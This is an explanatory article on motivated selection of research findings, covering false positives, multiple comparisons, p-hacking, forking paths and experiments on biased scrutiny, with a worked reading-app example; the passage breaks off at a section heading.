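# Motivated selection of research findings and the safeguards against it

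## Candidate findings, false positives and the points at which results are chosen

Motivated selection of research findings occurs when researchers pursue or report some results because they want them, rather than because the evidence for them is stronger. A study usually yields many candidate findings, which are results that researchers could report but have not yet decided whether to pursue. A published article contains only a few of these. Choosing among them need not involve fraud, and researchers may not notice that their preferences affect the choice. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers of science have studied how such choices happen, how much they weaken published evidence, and how well safeguards correct for them.

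Published studies support their authors' hypotheses remarkably often. In *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, Wicherts (2017) cites Fanelli's finding that the share of articles reporting evidence for the hypothesis they tested was over 90% in psychology and psychiatry, around 88% in biology and biochemistry, 83% in the agricultural sciences and 77% in plant and animal sciences. Wicherts uses basic statistics to argue that such figures are too good to be true.

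### The statistics of one study

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of work on statistical inference, Patra and Jha (2026) explain the main terms through an invented study. A school district is considering buying an app for 15 minutes of daily reading practice and first wants to find out whether it works. It picks 100 pupils at random to use the app for a term while another 100 carry on as usual, then gives them all the same test.

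The effect size is how much difference the app makes. The district measures it in standard deviations, which describe how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. App users score 0.30 standard deviations higher than the others; by convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. A different 200 pupils would have given a somewhat different number, since children differ. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between such samples. In this study it equals √(2/n), where n is the number of pupils in each group, so it is 0.141 for groups of 100. To halve it, the district would need four times as many pupils.

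The null hypothesis is the test's assumption that the app has no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the analysis, were true. The district's estimate lies 2.12 standard errors from zero (0.300 divided by 0.141), which gives a p-value of 0.034. If the app did nothing, about 3 in every 100 such studies would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

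In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) set out the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value describes data under a hypothesis and is not the probability of the hypothesis. A result of p = 0.034 therefore does not mean a 97% chance that the app works, though people often read it that way. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect either. Patra and Jha imagine a nationwide version of the trial with 10,000 pupils in each group and a gap of only 0.03 standard deviations, which again gives p = 0.034. The district had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost, so the nationwide result would be a good reason not to buy the app, while the smaller trial leaves the matter open.

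A false positive is a report of an effect that does not exist, and the false-positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none. A researcher who plans one test, runs it once and reports an effect whenever p falls below 0.05 has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This limit applies to the whole procedure, including every decision that leads to the reported result. If the researcher changes the procedure, the rate can change even though the formula for the p-value stays the same.

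Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. For a true effect of 0.2, a single planned test has a power of 0.52 with 200 pupils in each group and about 0.81 with 400. A non-significant result in a small study is therefore weak evidence that an effect is absent. Power also limits how often honest research can produce significant results. If every hypothesis in a field were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% of planned tests would be significant. Psychology's rate of more than 90% would require nearly all hypotheses to be true and power to be very high, but the studies that Patra and Jha cite point to low power. Some of the excess may arise because an article with several tests has several chances to report support, which is a form of selection if the article emphasises the successes.

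A p-value also leaves out how plausible the effect was to begin with. Bayes' rule brings this in, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before the data arrive, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. For the 100-pupil trial, Patra and Jha calculate a Bayes factor of about 2.2 in favour of some effect over exactly none. Someone who started at even odds would end at 2.2 to 1, a probability of about 69%. Someone who expected nine out of ten such apps to be useless would start at 1 to 9 and end at 2.2 to 9, a probability of about 20%. The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the first hypothesis predicts, and it ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 when Patra and Jha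 varied that assumption. Anywhere in that range the evidence is weak, much weaker than readers might expect from the phrase "statistically significant".

### Twenty tests and one winner

Suppose that the district measures 20 outcomes, among them spelling and vocabulary, and that the app affects none of them. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

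1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The expected number of false positives is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 such studies and found at least one false positive in 64.4% of them, with an average of 1.00 per study. Even with four measures, the published lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* puts the chance of at least one false positive at 18.5%. Scores from the same pupils tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this chance but does not change the expected number.

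Suppose the district reports only its best result, an effect on spelling with p = 0.034. If it tested only spelling, a useless app would produce a p-value that small about 3 times in 100. If it tested 20 outcomes and reported the best, a useless app would do so about half the time, because 1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 0.50. The spelling scores, effect size and p-value could be identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only the reported result cannot tell them apart by checking the calculation. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, which analyses they ran and how they chose which ones to report.

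Researchers who know how many tests were run can easily correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 outcomes a result must reach p < 0.0025. In Patra and Jha's simulation, this reduced the chance of at least one false positive to 4.7%, but it also made real effects harder to find. When the app truly improved 3 of the 20 outcomes by 0.4 standard deviations, uncorrected testing found 2.43 of the three on average, and about 22% of the effects it reported were false. With the correction, the average fell to 1.27. The method also requires an accurate count of the tests, which a researcher who tried several analyses and dropped most of them may be unable to give.

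### From question to publication

Candidate findings come from the choices made during a study as well as from a long list of outcomes. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 choices between the first idea for a study and its publication. Methodologists call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom" because they are open and can be made in more than one defensible way. The district would have to make many of them.

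Selection can begin before there are any data. The district's researchers read earlier studies of reading apps to settle on a question. Wicherts points out that early positive findings in prominent journals attract more citations than later, less favourable ones, so without a systematic search the researchers would read mostly about apps that worked and would start with prior odds that are too high. They then choose which pupils to study and what to measure. They also decide whether the test markers will know which pupils used the app, which matters because markers who know can see the improvement they expect.

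When the scores come in, the researchers must decide which ones to keep. Some children changed schools in the middle of the term, some hardly opened the app, and a few have scores so odd that they look like errors. There are reasonable arguments both for keeping these children's scores and for dropping them. The choice becomes biased when the researchers first compare the groups with and without these scores, then find the argument for the better-looking result more convincing.

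The researchers have many more options in the analysis. They can adjust for last year's scores or not, combine several tests into one scale, or look at younger and older children separately. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* shows that five decisions with five reasonable options each give 5^5, or 3,125, different analyses. Many of these would give similar answers, so the formula for independent tests does not apply, but they still give the researchers many chances to find a favourable one.

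The same chapter describes a real trial much like the district's. In 2015 Berkowitz and colleagues reported a year-long randomised trial of a maths app for families, and showed that children in families who were frequent users gained more in maths than the control group. But only access to the app was randomised, and families chose how often to use it. In 2016 Frank reanalysed the public data and found no significant effect when comparing the two assigned groups directly, a comparison missing from the original article. Berkowitz and colleagues may have planned their analysis from the start, or they may have tried several and preferred this one. Readers cannot tell which from the published record, and this doubt lowers the value of an otherwise careful trial.

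The district must also decide when to stop the trial. If it checks the scores every week and stops the first time p drops below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false positive, and the overall false-positive rate rises well above 5%.

Researchers also select results when they write the article. An article has room for one headline result, and the outcome that did best is the obvious choice. In medicine, regulators require researchers to register many trials in advance, so the plan can be compared with the article. Wicherts cites a series of such comparisons, which found that in many trials, and perhaps most, researchers changed which outcomes they presented as primary or secondary.

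Journals make the last selection, and many prefer new and positive results. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how Turner and colleagues measured the combined effect of all these choices for antidepressants. They compared published articles with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on trials that included over 12,000 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged 36 negative or questionable; 22 of these were never published, and 11 of the 14 that were published conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also overstated the size of the effect by 32% overall. Selection after the data were complete could therefore nearly double the apparent success rate of a class of drugs, although these counts do not separate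 trials that journals refused from trials that companies never submitted.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Most of the choices in the district's study are harmless if the researchers make them before they see the results. *Preregistration* uses this timing to distinguish two modes of research. In confirmatory research, the researchers fix their hypotheses and methods beforehand and then test the hypotheses. In exploratory research, they let the data guide their decisions and arrive at a hypothesis. One study can contain both, and many fall somewhere in between. A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that researchers file before they see the data, so that readers can tell which parts of a study are confirmatory and which are exploratory.

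Exploration is a legitimate part of science. Wicherts mentions that researchers discovered what Viagra does through a secondary outcome in a trial. The mistake is to use the same data to suggest a hypothesis and to test it. Wicherts illustrates this with 500 days of simulated random noise, which contained a clear and highly significant spike around day 148. A short online search turned up an explanation in Shakespeare's Sonnet 148, which is about love distorting what the eyes see. The spike was bound to pass a significance test because Wicherts had picked it for being extreme. There would be no reason to expect a spike on that day in a new run of noise.

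The district can treat its spelling result in the same way. An effect that stands out among 20 outcomes is a fair reason to run a second trial on new pupils, with spelling as the only outcome and a single planned test. If the app does nothing for spelling, the second trial has at most a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Candidate findings are especially plentiful in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems. A network passes numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which produces a single number, its activation. Researchers try to explain what these numbers do, for instance by collecting the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, or by switching the neuron off to see how the network's output changes. A feature is a pattern of activity that people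 can interpret, such as one that appears whenever a text mentions a certain city. A circuit is a small part of a network that, on the researchers' account, carries out a particular computation; Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, describes circuits as the processes by which features interact. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons seemed to have several unrelated roles. The most famous example, Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a long list of candidate features, few of them active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a very small language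 model. Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one language model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. With either approach, a researcher can inspect thousands of units in one network and write up the few that make the best story.

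## What motivated selection is and how a preference enters research

Selection is motivated when a researcher favours a finding because they want it, rather than because the evidence for it is better. This preference can decide whether they accept the finding without further checks, keep it in the analysis, build the next experiment on it or put it in an article. They may want the finding for financial or political reasons, because it supports a favourite theory, or just because it would make a tidy paper.

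The definition rests on a comparison. Hold the evidence for a finding fixed and change only whether the researcher wants it. There is motivated selection if

P(carried forward | same evidence, wanted) > P(carried forward | same evidence, unwanted)

Suppose an analyst in the school district's trial hopes that the reading app works, and reports a gain in spelling with p = 0.034. Her hope influenced the selection if she would have blamed a loss of the same size and p-value on a badly printed test and left it out. If she would have reported the loss too, her hope had no effect on the selection, however pleased she was with the gain. The gain may be real in either case, because the definition concerns how a finding got into the article, not whether it is correct.

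Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, which lead people to use the methods they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to use the methods they consider most likely to give the conclusion they want. But people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. A preference can therefore influence research most where the evidence is ambiguous and several choices are defensible, as they are at most stages of a study.

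### Fraud, publication bias, confirmation bias and merit

*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), a review of research on biased science, reserves the word "fraud" for intentional efforts to fabricate, conceal or distort evidence. A researcher who selects findings by knowingly hiding a bad result is therefore committing fraud. More typically, MacCoun says, the person wants a certain outcome but does not intend any bias and may be unaware of it. MacCoun also distinguishes advocacy, the selective use of evidence to promote a claim. This is accepted from lawyers, who do it openly, but becomes a problem when the audience believes the account is impartial.

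Publication bias is a difference between the published literature and all the research scientists carried out, as in the antidepressant trials. Motivated selection by authors is one cause, but journals that favour positive results can produce the same difference even if authors have no preference. A laboratory that publishes every study it completes can still practise motivated selection within each study, when it decides which analysis counts as the result.

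Confirmation bias is the hardest of these to separate from motivated selection. It favours what a person already believes, and a person can expect a result without wanting it. MacCoun describes one source, the positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis by looking mainly where it predicts that something will happen. Someone checking whether environmental rules reduce employment might look for places with strict rules and high unemployment, but not for places with strict rules and low unemployment. People do this even when they do not care about the answer. The two biases favour opposite results when a researcher expects a result she dreads, such as a harmful side effect of a treatment she developed. In most laboratories, though, researchers both believe and hope that their hypothesis is true, so the two biases favour the same result and are hard to tell apart.

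Selection on merit uses a standard that does not depend on the direction of the result. The district could report only outcomes that it measured with a reliable test, or only those with scores for at least 90% of the pupils. Either rule would exclude some findings, regardless of whether they showed gains or losses.

### Hard cases

A researcher might find that the app has no effect on spelling, believe the result and leave it out because it is dull. Nothing she publishes is false, but if she would have published a spelling gain, she has practised motivated selection. She dropped the null result because it was unwanted, and readers will see too many gains. If she thought spelling was a dull subject and would have left it out whatever the scores were, she was only choosing a topic, which does not distort the evidence on spelling.

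A second researcher finds that app users fell far behind in reading, although a dozen good trials of similar apps found gains, and goes back to check the code. Whether preference motivated the check depends on how the researcher would have treated a welcome result that conflicted just as sharply with earlier trials, such as a gain five times larger than anyone has seen. If the researcher would have checked the code then too, surprise explains the check better than preference does. If the researcher would have accepted the larger gain without checking, the check was motivated, even though it was sensible.

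The cold-fusion affair of 1989 came close to fraud. The electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to Philip Ball's article *The Trouble With Scientists* in *Nautilus*, when critics pointed out that the spike in their gamma-ray spectrum was at the wrong energy, Fleischmann and Pons moved it and said something vague about calibration. Instruments do need recalibrating, and a scientist may honestly discover this late. But it is hard to imagine them questioning the calibration if the spike had been at the right energy.

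In a single case like this one, nobody can observe what the researchers would have done with the opposite result. An experiment can come close by giving different people the same evidence and randomly varying who has reason to welcome it.

### Asymmetric scrutiny

The best-documented way for a preference to affect a conclusion is asymmetric scrutiny, which means checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. They can usually answer yes to the first question because some supporting evidence is nearly always available, and no to the second because nearly all evidence has some flaw.

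In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this with a sham medical test. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, in a passage reprinted by Decision Science News, students put saliva on a strip of paper to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited much longer before accepting the result. According to MacCoun, they were also more than twice as likely to test themselves again.

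Retesting after a frightening diagnosis is reasonable, especially for a rare condition, where many positive results are false alarms. MacCoun gives a reason to doubt that this was the whole explanation. The students with the bad result also rated the deficiency as less serious and more common than the other students did. They may also have been looking for comfort, since someone who doubts a diagnosis because the condition is rare has no reason to conclude that it is common.

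Harder scrutiny can also improve reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, used a logic puzzle that only about 20% of people usually solve. In its original form, the puzzle has four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The correct choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose E but overlook the 7.

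In the first study, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire and were told whether their emotions were highly changeable. They then tested the rule that everyone with one of these temperaments dies early, using four cards that each stood for a person. Of the students whose own temperament the rule linked to early death, 46% chose the right two cards, compared with 10% of the others. In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". When the stereotype was negative and about the student's own group, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity with the stereotype does not explain the difference, because students did no better than others on flattering stereotypes about their own group.

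In these experiments, disliking a rule made students look for the case that could refute it, which supports one half of asymmetric scrutiny. The other half has less support, because there is little sign that students who liked a rule tested it less well than students who were indifferent to it. The puzzle was solved by 14% of students given a flattering stereotype of their own group and 20% of those given a flattering stereotype of another group, but these samples had only 14 and 10 students. Most people seem to test claims poorly unless they have a reason to object. A wanted research result may therefore be accepted without any special effort to protect it, because nobody feels the need to attack it.

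Criticism of methods follows the same pattern. In a 1979 experiment that MacCoun describes, Lord and colleagues gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. For half of the students, they swapped which design produced which finding. Each side rated the study that agreed with it as better, whichever design it had. One supporter praised the careful choice of states when the comparison between states found deterrence, and another found many flaws in the choice when it did not. MacCoun reports that later studies reliably repeated this result among people with extreme views but had difficulty finding it among moderates.

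In a 1985 follow-up, Lord and colleagues found that telling people to be unbiased did not help, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the effect. The definition of motivated selection uses the same comparison, so people can apparently make it themselves when prompted.

Belief without desire may explain some of these results. Edwards and Smith (1996) start from the observation that people accept arguments that fit their prior beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that do not. They found that this difference was greatest among people with the strongest emotional convictions about the issue, which suggests that emotion adds to the effect of belief. But strong feelings usually accompany firm beliefs, and MacCoun considers it very hard to determine by experiment whether bias in general comes from motivation or cognition.

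### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

Besides scrutinizing the evidence they have, researchers decide how much to gather. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) extends Gilovich's idea to this decision. Motivated stopping means ending a search because the current best answer is welcome. Motivated continuation means prolonging a search, or postponing the conclusion, because the current best answer is unwelcome.

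A reader's comment on the essay gives Mario Lazzarini's measurement of pi as an example of motivated stopping. If someone drops sticks at random on a floor ruled with parallel lines, the share that cross a line depends on pi, so counting the crossings gives an estimate of it. Lazzarini's estimate was correct to six decimal places, far more accurate than such an experiment should be. According to the comment, he probably dropped the sticks in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, which is extremely close to pi. He could then have reached his estimate without faking any throws, by stopping when the count gave exactly that fraction.

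Yudkowsky's example of motivated continuation is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might predispose people both to smoke and to develop the disease. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms. His argument was logically sound, since correlation alone does not prove causation. His motives do not refute it, but they are a reason to ask whether he would have demanded as much evidence for a conclusion he liked. Motivated continuation is hard to criticise because a call for more evidence usually sounds responsible.

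Yudkowsky suggests looking at how hard the missing evidence is to get. Motivated stopping is more likely when someone settles on a comfortable conclusion while plenty of evidence that is quick and easy to get remains unexamined. For the district, rerunning the analysis without one doubtful school would take minutes, so failing to do it after a good result is suspicious. Motivated continuation is more likely when someone rejects an uncomfortable conclusion until evidence arrives that is expensive and years away, such as when the district demands a five-year national trial before accepting a bad result.

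The essay reports no experiments, but Ditto and Lopez's work fits it well. Waiting for the paper strip to turn green is a literal case of continuation. In another of their experiments, students judged a fellow student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, and they could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The cards contained very unfavorable information. Students who liked the person kept turning cards in search of something good, while those who disliked the person stopped after a few.

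### Reviewers and working scientists

Experiments on peer review have found similar effects among scientists, who, unlike students judging a sham medical test, are trained in the kind of evidence they assess and have a professional duty to be impartial. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent specialists in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript on whether rewards undermine people's own motivation, a claim that threatened their approach. The versions had identical methods and differed only in their results and discussion. The specialists rated the methods more highly when the results supported their views and were more willing to accept the paper. The manuscript also contained an accidental typing error, which MacCoun reports that reviewers were significantly more likely to notice when their version had unwelcome results. Because the error was relevant to the paper's quality and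 equally visible to everyone, this difference is unusually direct evidence that reviewers read unwelcome papers more closely.

Two other experiments varied the political meaning of the conclusion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) summarises both as background to its own study, which disputes an earlier finding that researchers' characteristics do not explain their results. Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript, which reported that students who had occupied a campus building had either greater or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when it reported greater well-being among the activists. Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. Those who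 read a version with a left-liberal conclusion rated the research design higher, although it was the same in every version.

A reviewer might defend such ratings by saying that an implausible result is a sign of poor methods. This defence is strongest when the report is vague and the reviewer has to guess what the researchers did, and weaker when the reviewer can read the design in full. People on both sides of a dispute can show the bias, including sceptics. In a study by Jonathan Koehler that MacCoun cites, experts on both sides of the debate over extrasensory perception rated studies more favourably when they agreed with the results, and the effect was stronger among the sceptics than among the parapsychologists.

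How researchers treat their own findings is harder to observe than how reviewers treat other people's, and the evidence is weaker. *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) describes the choice a researcher faces when a prediction fails. She can report the failure, or keep faith in the theory and reanalyse the data, collect more, or change the procedure. If she does this until the prediction comes true, the theory was never at risk of being refuted. In a survey Greenwald published in 1975, many researchers said they persevered in this way and were reluctant to write up failed predictions. Greenwald and colleagues add that editors rarely have the chance to act on their supposed prejudice against such papers, because researchers seldom submit them.

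Their main case is the sleeper effect, the idea that a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. It appeared in most social psychology textbooks between 1955 and 1975. In 1971 Thomas Cook pointed out that the best-known studies had shown only that a distrusted message lost influence more slowly than a trusted one, not that it became more persuasive. Researchers had accepted this weaker pattern as confirmation. Seven further tests by Gillig and Greenwald found no increase in persuasion either. Later experiments did produce one, but only when people learned that the source was untrustworthy after reading the message. Researchers might have found this condition much earlier if they had compared the procedures that worked with those that failed.

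The history shows how repeated attempts can turn a narrow result into a general claim, but not how much of this came from desire. Greenwald and colleagues say that their own group, which had often reported failures, was fixated on the same theory for years. They also suggest that the profession selects for this habit, because researchers whose predictions keep coming true are more likely to stay in research and train the next generation.

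### Coding errors

Asymmetric scrutiny would matter a great deal if it determined which mistakes researchers correct. Mistakes in computer code are common. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) cites a mass replication project that found them in a quarter of recent articles in leading economics and political science journals. Errors overlooked at random make results less reliable without favouring either side, but if researchers find mainly the errors that count against the result they want, the errors that remain will favour it.

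Ferman and Finamor tested a related claim on 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six real trials, all with positive effects, of programmes that matched teaching to pupils' level. More than 87% then predicted an effect within the range of those trials. Next, they analysed invented data from a similar programme in two states. In the data, 99 stood for a missing test score, as explained in the accompanying notes, and anyone who treated it as a real score got a wrong answer. For one group, this mistake made the programme look harmful in the first state and helpful in the second. For the other group, the order was reversed. Without the mistake, the effect was about zero in both states.

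Only 7.8% of applicants who had shown they could run a basic regression spotted the trap in the first state when the mistake gave the expected positive result. When it gave the unexpected negative result, the share was 1.03 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Ferman and Finamor had registered this comparison in advance. After the experiment, they realised that the second state offered another way to estimate the same quantity, and combining the two estimates gave a difference of 1.41 points (p = 0.051). The paper's headline figure, that people are almost 20% more likely to detect errors when results are unexpected, is 1.41 divided by 7.8. Ferman and Finamor disclose the change, and the second method is sensible and more precise. But they chose it after seeing the data, so the evidence is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem.

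The experiment also leaves the question of motivated selection open, because it varied whether a result was expected, and the applicants had no reason to want the programme to work. Ferman and Finamor only conjecture that the same thing happens with results that researchers want. Even if the 1.41-point difference is exactly right, the bias in this task would be tiny. If errors of 0.15 standard deviations occur equally often in both directions, and people catch 7.8% of those in the expected direction and 9.2% of the rest, the uncaught errors would shift the average estimate by about 0.001 standard deviations. The much larger problem was that more than 90% of the applicants missed the error in the first state, whichever way it pointed. Researchers with months to work and a career at stake may check far more, which gives their preferences more opportunity to influence what they check.

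### A worked example

Redoing studies selectively can have a much larger effect than this. Suppose the reading app does nothing, and the estimate from each trial, measured in standard errors, follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The analyst hopes for a gain, so she reports the estimate if it is positive. If it is negative, she looks for a fault in the trial, finds one, discards the estimate and reruns the trial once with new pupils. She reports the second estimate whatever it is.

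Half of the time the first estimate is positive, and the average of a standard normal variable when it is positive is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The other half of the time she reports a fresh estimate, which averages zero. The average reported estimate is therefore

½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0 = 0.40

standard errors. In a trial with 100 pupils in each group, this equals a gain of about 0.056 standard deviations from an app that does nothing.

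The false-positive rate rises as well. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for gains, reports an effect when the estimate exceeds 1.645. The first trial passes this mark 5% of the time. The second trial takes place half of the time and also passes it 5% of the time, so the overall rate is

0.05 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.075

or 7.5%. If she were willing to repeat the trial until she got a positive estimate, the average would rise to 0.80 standard errors and the false-positive rate to 10%.

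No single step here is dishonest. The analyst reports real numbers, the faults she finds may be real, and repeating a faulty trial is good practice. The bias arises because she looks for faults only after a loss, although trials that show a gain have just as many. If she repeated every trial and always reported the second estimate, the average estimate would be zero and the false-positive rate 5%, so the repetition itself does not cause the bias.

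### When extra checks are rational

One objection is that surprising results deserve extra checks because they are more often wrong. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 reading apps help pupils and 20 harm them, and that one analysis in 20 contains an error that reverses the result. Then 49 of the helpful apps will appear harmful, 19 of the harmful apps will appear harmful, and one harmful app will appear helpful. A harmful result therefore has a 72% chance of being wrong (49 out of 68), while only one of the 932 helpful results is wrong. An analyst with limited time should check the harmful results first.

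MacCoun accepts a version of this argument and calls the behaviour skeptical processing. Two people can read the same evidence without bias and still reach different conclusions because they started with different prior odds. They may also need different amounts of proof before they act. If a false positive costs u(FP) and a false negative costs u(FN), a person should accept a claim once its probability exceeds

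p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

If a district considers buying a useless app three times as bad as missing a useful one, its p* is 0.75. For a district with the opposite priorities, p* is only 0.25. Both could be reasonable, although they would reach different verdicts on the same trial.

This defence has limits. MacCoun argues that different consequences of error can justify different verdicts, but not different judgements of how strongly the same data support a claim. They therefore do not excuse the reviewers who rated identical methods as better or worse depending on the conclusion. Prior odds can excuse extra checks only as far as the evidence behind them is sound, and a hopeful researcher may overrate that evidence.

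Even a researcher who has good reason to believe her conclusion can bias the published record. Suppose that analysts everywhere expect apps to help and so recheck only the harmful results, but 500 of the 1,000 apps do harm. Errors make 25 helpful apps look harmful and 25 harmful apps look helpful. Rechecking corrects only the first 25 errors. The record now contains half as many mistakes, but all of them favour the apps, and it shows 525 helpful apps instead of 500. Without rechecking, the errors would have cancelled out in the total. Readers who share the analysts' expectation will count that expectation twice, once in their prior odds and again in the published results it helped to select.

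## Researcher degrees of freedom and whether preferences steer them

A preference can change a result only where the researcher has a choice. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for such choices. One of its examples is how psychologists treat very fast and very slow answers in reaction-time experiments. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5% of answers, while others dropped all answers under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. For slow answers, the fixed cutoffs ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is plainly wrong, so a researcher who prefers the result under one of them can easily defend using that rule.

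### P-hacking, HARKing and forking paths

P-hacking means trying analyses until one is statistically significant and reporting that one. *Pre-registration* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2021) argues that honest and competent researchers find p-hacking hard to avoid. A researcher who runs an analysis with and without the people who failed an attention check will probably convince herself that the version with the significant result was better anyway, and she may later forget that she ran the other.

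HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. The district's analyst would be HARKing if she tested 20 outcomes, found a gain only in spelling, and wrote an introduction explaining why she had expected one. This would be HARKing even if she reported all 20 tests. She would be p-hacking without HARKing if she predicted a spelling gain from the start and then tried different exclusion rules until the gain became significant. Wicherts and colleagues point out that vague hypotheses leave room for HARKing. For example, someone who predicts only that the app "affects" spelling can claim success after either a gain or a loss.

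Forking paths are the analyses a researcher would have run if the data had come out differently. They can distort the evidence even when she calculated only one p-value and had her general hypothesis from the start.

### One analysis, run once

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains this with four procedures. Let y be the data, T the test and φ the decisions about how to run it, such as which pupils to exclude and which scores to compare.

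- T(y): there is only one possible test.
- T(y; φ): there are many possible tests, but the researcher chose one before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that many researchers run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. When critics raise the problem of multiple comparisons, these researchers think they are being accused of running many tests and reporting the best. They answer, truthfully, that they ran only one, but this does not mean that they chose it in advance.

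The reading trial shows how one test can have the false-positive rate of two. Suppose the app does nothing, and the analyst thinks it might affect either younger or older pupils, who are equally numerous. She draws a chart of the average scores, sees that app users and other pupils differ more among the younger children, and tests only that group. Her test will be significant whenever the larger of the two differences is big enough. The chance that neither is big enough is 0.95², so her false-positive rate is

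1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or almost 10%. She would have had the same rate if she had tested both groups and reported the better result. Looking at the chart had the same effect as running the second test.

Published examples are less clear-cut. Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 article by Petersen and colleagues on men's arm circumference and views on redistributing wealth. Petersen and colleagues found no overall association, but reported that the link between bigger arms and opposition to redistribution was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this pattern became significant only after they removed two survey questions that agreed poorly with the others. Poor agreement was a reasonable ground for removing the questions, but readers cannot know whether Petersen and colleagues would have examined them as closely if the full set had given a significant result.

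Gelman and Loken also discuss Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on extrasensory perception. In one of them, 100 students guessed where pictures would appear, and did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem told critics that earlier research had led him to predict success with erotic pictures, and that he had left open whether students would succeed with the others. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but argue that the same theory could have explained other results. If the students had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, for example, he could have said that arousal interfered with their abilities. One scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones, and a researcher may not notice how many different results would have counted as success.

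Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran, because a p-value is already a statement about data that never occurred, and so depends on what the researcher would have done with such data. The logic is sound, but readers can rarely use it to work out how much to adjust a particular p-value, because nobody has a list of the other possible tests. Gelman and Loken add that the problem matters much less when effects are large and measurements are precise.

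### How four choices affect the false-positive rate

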